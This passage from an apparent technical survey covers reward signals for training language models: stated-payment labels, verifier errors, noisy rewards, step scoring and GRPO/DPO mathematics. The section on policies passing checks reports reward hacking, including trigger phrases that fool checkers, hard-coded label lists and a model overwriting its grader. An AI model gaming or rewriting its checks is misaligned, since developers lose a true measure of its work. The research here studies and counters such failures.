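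The test cannot show that training on these preferences would suppress useful reasoning, because the team did not train a policy on them. It also includes only pairs in which both answers are correct, like those from problems 1 and 2 in the example, where A has a small advantage. A normal preference dataset would also include pairs like those from problem 3, where the careful answer is right and the direct one is wrong. Annotators who notice the error would favour the careful answer, so the effect of training depends on how common each kind of pair is. People also may not share the preferences of the two Gemini models.

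### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure directly how much better one response is than another, which rankings leave out. They asked five people to compare two responses and state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Economists often use this measure, called willingness to pay, to estimate how much people value something. If people's utility increases in proportion to money, a dollar has the same value on every prompt, unlike a step on a five-point scale.

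The team collected more than 25,000 of these labels on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Some labels measured value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The annotators estimated that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a response. On a small shared set, their labels agreed about 67% of the time.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly, but those experiments did not involve chatbot responses. The team also divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which puts annotators on a common scale but removes any real difference in how much they care overall.

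To train on these labels, the team changed the DPO loss into a regression that they call cardinal DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)] - w\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the stated payment, which is the target for the gap between the two responses. If data is unlimited and payments accurately reflect the developer's preferences, reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to those payments finds the best model available. Cardinal DPO does too, under the assumptions that make DPO equivalent to RLHF.

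Whitfill and Slocum argue that their data contradict Bradley–Terry because the payments do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, since Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in judgments of a single pair and makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair. They also found that cardinal DPO predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This suggests that the payments contain a consistent signal, though a model trained on payments has an obvious advantage at predicting them.

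#### Choosing between two whole models

In the most direct test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose the better response and said how much they would pay for it. They then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted a single number, which set the weight of each model in a mixture. With one response per model and prompt, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total payment.

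Cardinal DPO selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where they disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The payments therefore helped predict which model people preferred, although counting wins was usually enough.

The advantage may look larger than it is for two reasons. The team had piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that gave promising results. People also stated payments before choosing a model, so they may have based their choice on the amounts they had just given.

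#### Training a chatbot

The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With labels simulated by a reward model, cardinal DPO achieved 50% more reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large reward gaps. This shows how useful knowing the exact size of each gap could be, but these sizes came from a reward model and lacked the noise of human labels.

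With the human labels, the results were much closer. The table's percentages for pairs show how often a trained model ranked the preferred response higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it was one of substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
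| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| ArenaHard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as one would expect if it traded small improvements for large ones. But both methods were close to chance on the full set of pairs. The gain on ArenaHard is about ten of its 500 prompts, and the team reports no significance test.

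The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO ranked 50%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both fell to 34%, well below chance. Cardinal DPO was at least as good as DPO at each setting, but the results varied so much with $\beta$ that it is hard to say how much the payments helped.

These experiments provide little evidence about reasoning because the training data were chat conversations. The DPO and cardinal DPO models had nearly identical scores on tests of knowledge and problem solving: 56.7% and 56.4% on MMLU, and 30.5% and 30.6% on AGIEval. Whether stated payments would help a model choose between careful and direct reasoning remains untested.

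## Correctness checks as numerical rewards

Unlike rankings, a verifier's scores can be added up across problems. But a verifier can make mistakes, and how much they harm training depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause them than on how many there are.

### From a written answer to a score

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides the work of a mathematics checker into three steps. Suppose the policy ends its solution to the divisor problem by writing 24 in a box:

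1. The checker extracts the answer by finding the box and copying its contents.
2. It normalises the answer, for example by deleting spaces and dollar signs.
3. It compares the result with the reference answer. One checker in Xin's tests first looks for an identical string, then for a number within 0.01% of the reference, and finally uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

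The algebra program can match $x(x+1)$ with $x^2+x$. A checker that only compares strings would give that correct answer a 0.

For code, the checker extracts the program and runs it on a set of tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) uses short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward is the share of tests passed. A program that passes two of the three earns 0.67, one that crashes earns 0, and an answer without a marked block of code earns −0.25. Other developers give a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

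For formal proof, the policy writes in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof as a whole and needs no reference answer, but the formal statement of the problem can be faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some of the statements were vacuous, so proving them solves nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

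### What the number adds and what it leaves out

A score can show that every answer is wrong. If the policy answers the divisor question with 6, 12 and 18, an annotator can still rank the three answers, but the verifier gives each a score of 0.

The average score is also a success rate. If 4 of 16 attempts at the divisor problem are correct and 12 of 16 attempts at a geometry problem are, the averages are 0.25 and 0.75, which shows that the divisor problem is harder for the policy. The developer can add up these averages over many problems to see which of two policies solves more. With only 16 attempts per problem, the estimates are rough (the standard error is about 0.11). GRPO also gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same score.

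The score depends only on the final result. Suppose the policy swaps two exponents and factorises 360 as 2² × 3³ × 5, which is actually 540. It adds one to each exponent, multiplies 3 × 4 × 2 and gets 24, the correct answer, so the verifier gives the solution a 1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists such lucky answers as one way training with verifiable rewards can fail, because the policy also learns from the faulty reasoning. The score also ignores clarity and, as with the wrong answer of 6, partial progress.

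### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's answer is correct. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $n$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns 1 with probability $1-n$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so the expected reward is

$$p(1-n) + (1-p)f = f + (1-f-n)\,p$$

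With $f = 0.05$ and $n = 0.15$, a policy that is right 40% of the time earns 0.37 on average, and one that is right 50% of the time earns 0.45. A ten-point improvement in accuracy therefore raises the average reward by only 0.08. The first term, $f$, adds the same amount whatever the policy does, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. This leaves the factor $1-f-n$, known as Youden's $J$.

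Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this factor does to GRPO. The expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{1-f-n}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the expected reward. In the example with $p = 0.4$, this gap is 1.66, compared with 2.04 for a perfect checker, so the policy still learns, only more slowly. If $J$ is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and the policy drifts. If $f = 0.6$ and $n = 0.5$, wrong answers earn a reward more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

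According to this theory, random errors with a positive $J$ affect only the speed of learning, though that effect can be large. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of wrong answers to a quarter if the checker gives no false negatives, but only to a half if it gives any. Without false negatives, nearly all answers get the same score once the policy is nearly always right, and dividing by the small standard deviation of the scores amplifies the few remaining failures. False negatives keep the standard deviation high, which limits this amplification.

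Training runs are also finite, so checker errors can lower the final score. In Rad and colleagues' experiments on Python problems, a policy trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8. With a checker at $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Errors tied to a style of answer redirect it

The formula treats $f$ and $n$ as fixed, but a policy can change them if the checker's mistakes depend on how the policy writes. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain word. The policy uses the word in 5% of its answers, which are correct 10% of the time, and its other answers are correct 40% of the time. The checker accepts about 7% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so $J$ is 0.93, higher than in the first example. But answers with the word always get a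 reward of 1, while the others average 0.4, so training makes the word more common. Once the policy always uses the word, the average reward is 1 and the success rate is 10%.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this outcome with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then do mostly correct arithmetic. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. To include the word, the policy wrote code that it could not run and made up the output.

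The team predicts such outcomes by measuring, at the start of training, how often the policy uses the word or phrase and whether answers containing it are more or less accurate than average. A common phrase causes collapse if answers containing it are less accurate, and a plateau if they are more accurate. Rare phrases found in less accurate answers tend to disappear before the policy can exploit them.

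A checker that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse results. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, accuracy plateaued. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the sum, it made fewer errors, but the results were worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Consistent false negatives did much less damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Another, OLMo, learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

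### How often real checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. The checkers did worse on answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated results. On general science questions, one checker recognised only 47% of correct answers.

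Many of these errors are trivial. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and gave them to four checkers. The strictest checker accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of one widely used configuration. These are not error rates for actual training, because policies don't write all these variants equally often, but they show that different checkers can give the same policy quite different scores.

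Xin also found that the checker that allows a difference of 0.01% accepts some wrong answers when the correct answer is large. It rejects 25 as the number of divisors of 360, which is 24, but it accepted every off-by-one error when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

A language model can recognise correct answers that the rules miss, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collect these measurements, the first two from the same study:

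| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on calibration sets | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Tests for code also tend to accept incorrect solutions. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests written by language models had the opposite fault, with 61.9% wrongly rejecting the reference repair.

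A common compromise is to apply the rules first and use a small model to recheck the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%. *TinyV* (2025) used a similar method and reports faster learning and better final results. But when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted. After about 450 steps, the measured reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The fine-tuned model had been more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but this did not predict how reliably it would check the policy's answers during training.

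Language models that explain their verdict before giving it seem especially easy to fool. Some accept a response that is just a single colon. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

### Training on noisy and wrong labels

Experiments on noisy rewards seem to disagree, largely because they use different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. With 20% of groups reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored within 1 point of the 0.890 it scored with correct rewards, although the uncertainty allows a loss of about 3 points. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so at a noise rate of 20% the expected advantage is $0.8A - 0.2A = 0.6A$, which has the same sign as $A$.

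Reversing the rewards of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the scores equal, so every advantage is zero. Reversing just one marks that answer as the group's only failure and gives it an advantage of −2.65.

Instead of running the tests, Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict the results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model making the predictions, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the smaller model lowered the score far more than the moderate random noise did.

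Wrong reference answers are worse than random noise because they reward the same mistake every time. In an influential 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, training with a model's own wrong answers as the reference came within 5% of training with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those wrong answers with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and excluded the 16.4% that matched a valid answer. Training on the rest gave results 8% to 10% below those from correct answers, and no better than rewarding the policy for putting anything in a box. Existing corrections for noise did not help.

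Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found that 62% of 600 sampled reference queries needed correction, and that training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5% to 12%. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from correcting the reference answers than from using a more elaborate algorithm.

### Random rewards and what the model already knows

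Shao and colleagues also reported that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that incorrect rewards also improve the newer Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo, and attributed this to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the model's strength instead, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

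*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bad rewards work when the model is already good at the task. The paper measured how good a model was by how often at least one of several attempts was correct. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B was strong at mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B was weak. Both were strong at the "Operation" puzzles in the KOR-Bench benchmark and weak at the SynLogic logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent after training.

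| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
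| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |

Correct rewards gave the best results in every column. Random and incorrect rewards helped on tasks that the models were already good at, and mostly failed elsewhere. Memorisation cannot explain all of these gains, because random and incorrect rewards also helped on the Operation puzzles. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 21% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, but none of the Operation puzzles.

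Part of the gain may have a more ordinary cause. In the format row, rewarding Qwen only for its format gave 14.5 of the 16.7 points that random rewards gave on MATH-500, so the model may mainly have learned to present answers it could already find. Learning the format explains less of the gain on Operation. Qwen's rise from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic with random rewards is one of the exceptions to the pattern.

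In a follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison within a single model. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training, using synthetic arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into its original training data. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones learned only from correct rewards. Random rewards produced large gains only after the start of *mid-training*, a stage that uses more high-quality and task-focused text.

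In one test, the team trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The version from the end of the first stage gained 2.9 points on average, and the one from the start of mid-training gained 13.7, so the difference must come from the models. But results varied widely between the 16 runs, and a developer cannot pick the best run without correct answers to test it on. Random rewards are therefore of little use for training. They are still useful as a control, because the model has learned nothing about correctness from a new reward that does no better than a random one.

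### Rewards from the model's own votes

The method in the last row of the table computes rewards from the model's own answers. The model answers a problem several times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and every answer that matches it receives a reward of 1.

Rewarding answers that match the majority can work even when the majority is usually wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If sixteen answers are all wrong and the most common one appears twice, the other fourteen still correctly receive a 0.

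The advantage disappears as the policy grows more uniform. If all sixteen answers contain the same mistake, every reward is wrong. In one long run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. A study of several such self-generated rewards found that all eventually collapsed, even the most stable by about 1,000 steps.

A little outside checking prevents much of this. One method rewards the majority answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, close to the 35.56 it averaged when trained on correct answers. Another method avoided collapse by obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems, but only when it chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

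### Scoring each step

Scoring each step could reward partial progress and penalise lucky answers. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *outcome reward models*, which score the final answer, from *process reward models*, which score the intermediate steps. A process reward model could give credit for the correct factorisation in the wrong answer about 360, and lower the score of the solution that reaches 24 by way of 540.

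The best-known step labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). People read solutions to competition problems and marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The team trained a model to predict these labels and scored each solution by the model's estimated probability that every step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote.

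A program can also produce the labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the final answer is correct. This is much cheaper than human labeling, but it measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is valid.

DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and abandoned them. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels were too expensive at scale. It also concluded that such a model leads to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the human labels from Lightman and colleagues are wrong.

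Lightman and colleagues used their scorer only to choose among finished solutions, so the policy could not adapt to it. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can adapt, and the 2026 results in Gupta and Joshi's survey support DeepSeek's concern. When one team used a process reward model as the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. In another experiment, 43% of the gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, so wording accounted for much of the gain.

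Step scores seem to work better as a supplement to outcome checks. The team that saw the collapse avoided it by using the process reward model only when every answer in a group was wrong, since the outcome check gives no signal for those groups. On all other problems, higher step scores don't increase the policy's reward.

### Policies that learn to pass the check

A policy can also exploit a check that runs exactly as written. The classic case is *special-casing*, where, for example, a program that should sort any list instead returns a hard-coded output for each list in the tests.

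*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), one of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, describes a close equivalent. The task was to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did so on as many as 74% of the hard tasks. In one training run, the measured reward began to diverge from the true reward after about 250 steps. The remedy was to also check the answer on another version of the task with the same logical structure, where a list of labels fails but a real rule still works.

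A policy that can modify its checker can game it more drastically. In another 2026 experiment, Phi-4-mini solved programming problems with the ability to overwrite the program that graded it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanied such shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of attempts that scored high on it. Overwriting fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Overwriting was still common, so it is safer to put the grader where the policy cannot write to it.

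Policies can also learn to cheat from example solutions. Researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps. Removing the cheating examples beforehand prevented this.

Models do not always learn to exploit weak tests. In a study of one set of Python problems, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Weak tests can also be repaired cheaply, and one project fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Stricter graders for agents that use tools cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

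*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. A rising reward looks the same whether the policy is learning the task or learning to exploit the checker's weakness. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers with a more reliable source and using the results to correct the updates.

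Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest how much auditing this can take. When accuracy would otherwise have plateaued, using the true checker for one training step in ten undid most of the damage. To prevent collapse, they had to use it for every second step. Even then, in most cases the policy kept its trigger phrase while learning to combine it with correct arithmetic.

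## How much of a reward's size survives the policy update

Verifiers, reward models and human graders all produce numbers. Before updating the policy, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each number and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and each step removes some information.

### Shifting and stretching a group's rewards

Suppose we replace every reward $r_i$ in a group by $a r_i + b$, with $a > 0$. The average changes in the same way, and the standard deviation is multiplied by $a$, so

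$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\,\mathrm{mean} + b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}$$

Changing the unit and zero point of the rewards in a group leaves GRPO's advantages the same, apart from the effect of the very small constant in the denominator. This holds even if the change differs from group to group, whereas a cardinal scale permits only a single change applied to all prompts.

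GRPO's normalisation can be useful because the advantages stay the same if a grader scores every answer one point lower or compresses all the scores evenly into half the scale. The scale of the rewards also no longer affects their weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the ordinary penalised objective, doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, but in GRPO it has no effect.

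With two answers, however, the only information left from the rewards is which answer scored higher. The average lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, even though the standard deviation is 0.4 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

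Larger groups keep more. The table compares three rewards with the ranks of the same answers:

| | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Advantages from the rewards | 0.82 | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| Ranks as rewards | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantages from the ranks | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

With the rewards, GRPO reinforces the middle answer almost as strongly as the best one. With the ranks, it neither reinforces nor discourages the middle answer. GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so the gap between the top two answers is still one ninth of the gap between the lower two. It discards the overall spread, so rewards of 0.51, 0.509 and 0.5 would give the same advantages as 1, 0.9 and 0. In general, a group of $G$ rewards has $G$ independent values, and setting the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 leaves $G - 2$ of them.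 That is none for a pair and 14 for the groups of 16 that DeepSeek used for R1.

We can also write the update pair by pair. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of the logarithm of answer $i$'s probability, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that answer more likely. If we leave out clipping and the penalty, and write $\mathrm{std}$ for the group's standard deviation, the update is

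$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G^2\,\mathrm{std}} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Each pair of answers counts in proportion to the difference between their rewards. In the example, the pair of best and worst answers counts ten times as much as the pair of best and middle answers. If ranks replaced the rewards, it would count only twice as much.

Plain preference training drops the factor $r_i - r_j$, so it treats a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 alike, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They weighted each pair by its gap and got better results than with either unweighted preference training or ordinary policy-gradient methods. However, they worked on routing and packing problems rather than language, and in those problems a program can calculate the exact value of every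 solution with almost no compute.

### When answers are only right or wrong

For a verifier that gives 1 or 0, the update takes a simple form. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the group's answers are correct. The average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{+} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad A_{-} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Write $\bar s_{+}$ for the average gradient of the correct answers and $\bar s_{-}$ for that of the incorrect ones. The correct answers make up a fraction $p$ of the group and the incorrect ones a fraction $1-p$, which gives

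$$g = p\,A_{+}\,\bar s_{+} + (1-p)\,A_{-}\,\bar s_{-} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big)$$

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The correct and incorrect answers have equal total weight, and the difference between their average log-probability gradients is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.43. This factor reaches its maximum of 0.5 when 4 answers are correct. When 0 or 8 are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the policy update.

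Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often a group gives no signal because all its answers receive the same score. If the policy solves a problem with probability $q$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. For groups of 8, that is under 1% when $q$ is one half and 66% when $q$ is 5%. Using recorded success rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they found that 44% of groups of 8 would give no signal. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards such groups and samples others to fill the batch. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses this rule to train on mathematics.

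Small groups also weaken the average update on hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 answers yields 54% of the update that a very large group would give. Reaching 95% takes 69 answers, compared with 11 for a problem the policy solves half the time. A developer who uses the same group size for every problem therefore loses much more of the update on hard problems than on those the policy solves half the time.

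### The same difference in DPO

The DPO update for one preference pair contains the same kind of difference:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big(s_w - s_l\big), \qquad M = \beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The margin $M$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. At the start $M$ is 0 and the factor $\sigma(-M)$ is 0.5. The factor rises to 0.95 when the policy has moved the wrong way and $M$ is −3, and falls to 0.05 when $M$ is 3. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

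Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, subtitled *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, drew attention to this resemblance. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, then stated it as a theorem. For a group with $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect answers, $\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}$ is the average of $s_w - s_l$ over all $mn$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. GRPO and DPO both add up such differences with positive weights:

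| | Weight on each difference | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\sqrt{mn}/(m+n)$, shared equally among the group's pairs | how many answers are correct |
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-M)$ | how the policy already ranks the pair |

The theorem requires rewards of 0 or 1, at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and unclipped updates that treat each answer as a whole. The pairwise formula above shows that with graded rewards, GRPO still adds up differences between better and worse answers with positive weights. Each weight then grows with the gap between the two answers' rewards, which doesn't affect DPO's weight.

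Even under the theorem's conditions, the two algorithms can change the policy differently. A batch sums differences from many pairs, and the direction of the sum depends on how each pair is weighted. Truong and colleagues' conclusion that DPO preserves GRPO's direction therefore holds only for a single pair. In their own experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model that uses tools, basic DPO, trained on pairs built from the policy's fresh attempts, scored 61.6% on the question-answering benchmark Bamboogle and 30.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A GRPO-based method scored 69.6% and 40.0%. The second difference is only three problems, because the examination has 30. The team's full method, which also compares intermediate steps, beat both methods.

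Ordinary DPO differs from GRPO in three further ways:

- DPO's pairs are normally fixed, while GRPO's answers are fresh. Once the policy always solves a problem, GRPO stops learning from it, but DPO keeps returning to the old pair with a shrinking weight.
- GRPO clips the probability ratio. This has no effect if the policy makes just one update on each batch of answers, because the ratio is then exactly 1, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per batch, so clipping played no part in the original GRPO run.
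- DPO needs the reference policy to compute $M$, whereas GRPO uses it only in the optional penalty.

### Two answers per problem

If GRPO mainly contrasts good answers with bad ones, two answers per problem might be enough. Wu and colleagues showed that although a single pair gives a very poor estimate of the success rate, the estimate improves over many pairs. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $q$. A correct answer gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 if its partner is also correct, so its average advantage is $1 - q$. A wrong answer averages $-q$. Subtracting the true success rate from each reward, without rescaling, would give the same values. For binary rewards, then, reducing each pair to a comparison loses nothing on average, because the frequency of mixed pairs reflects the success rate.

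The team tested groups of 2 and 16 answers on three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across five mathematics benchmarks, models trained with groups of 2 averaged 98.1% of the performance of those trained with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. That 98.1% somewhat overstates the method's success, because the models could already solve many problems before training. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 65.1% to 74.4% on MATH-500 with groups of 2 and to 76.0% with groups of 16, so the smaller groups achieved 85% of the gain.

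The main worry with groups of two is hard problems, where both attempts will often fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises larger groups when the success rate is below 10%. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs are as likely to contain a correct answer as one group of 16. That is right when both methods generate the same total number of answers, but in the experiments the two-answer runs generated only an eighth as many. This may be why the DeepSeek model did clearly worse with groups of 2 on the 2025 mathematics examination, where it solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16.

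Wu and colleagues analysed only binary rewards, and their argument does not carry over to graded ones. Suppose a policy uses two strategies equally often on a problem. The cautious strategy always earns 0.6. The bold one earns 0.7 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.42. The bold strategy wins 60% of direct comparisons, so with groups of two its average advantage is +0.1 and the cautious strategy's is −0.1, and training would shift the policy towards the strategy with the lower average reward. With very large groups, the standard deviation is nearly the same in every group, so the advantages follow the average rewards and favour the cautious strategy. A developer who wants to maximise the average of graded rewards should therefore avoid very small groups or leave out the division by the standard deviation.

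### Which prompts count for more

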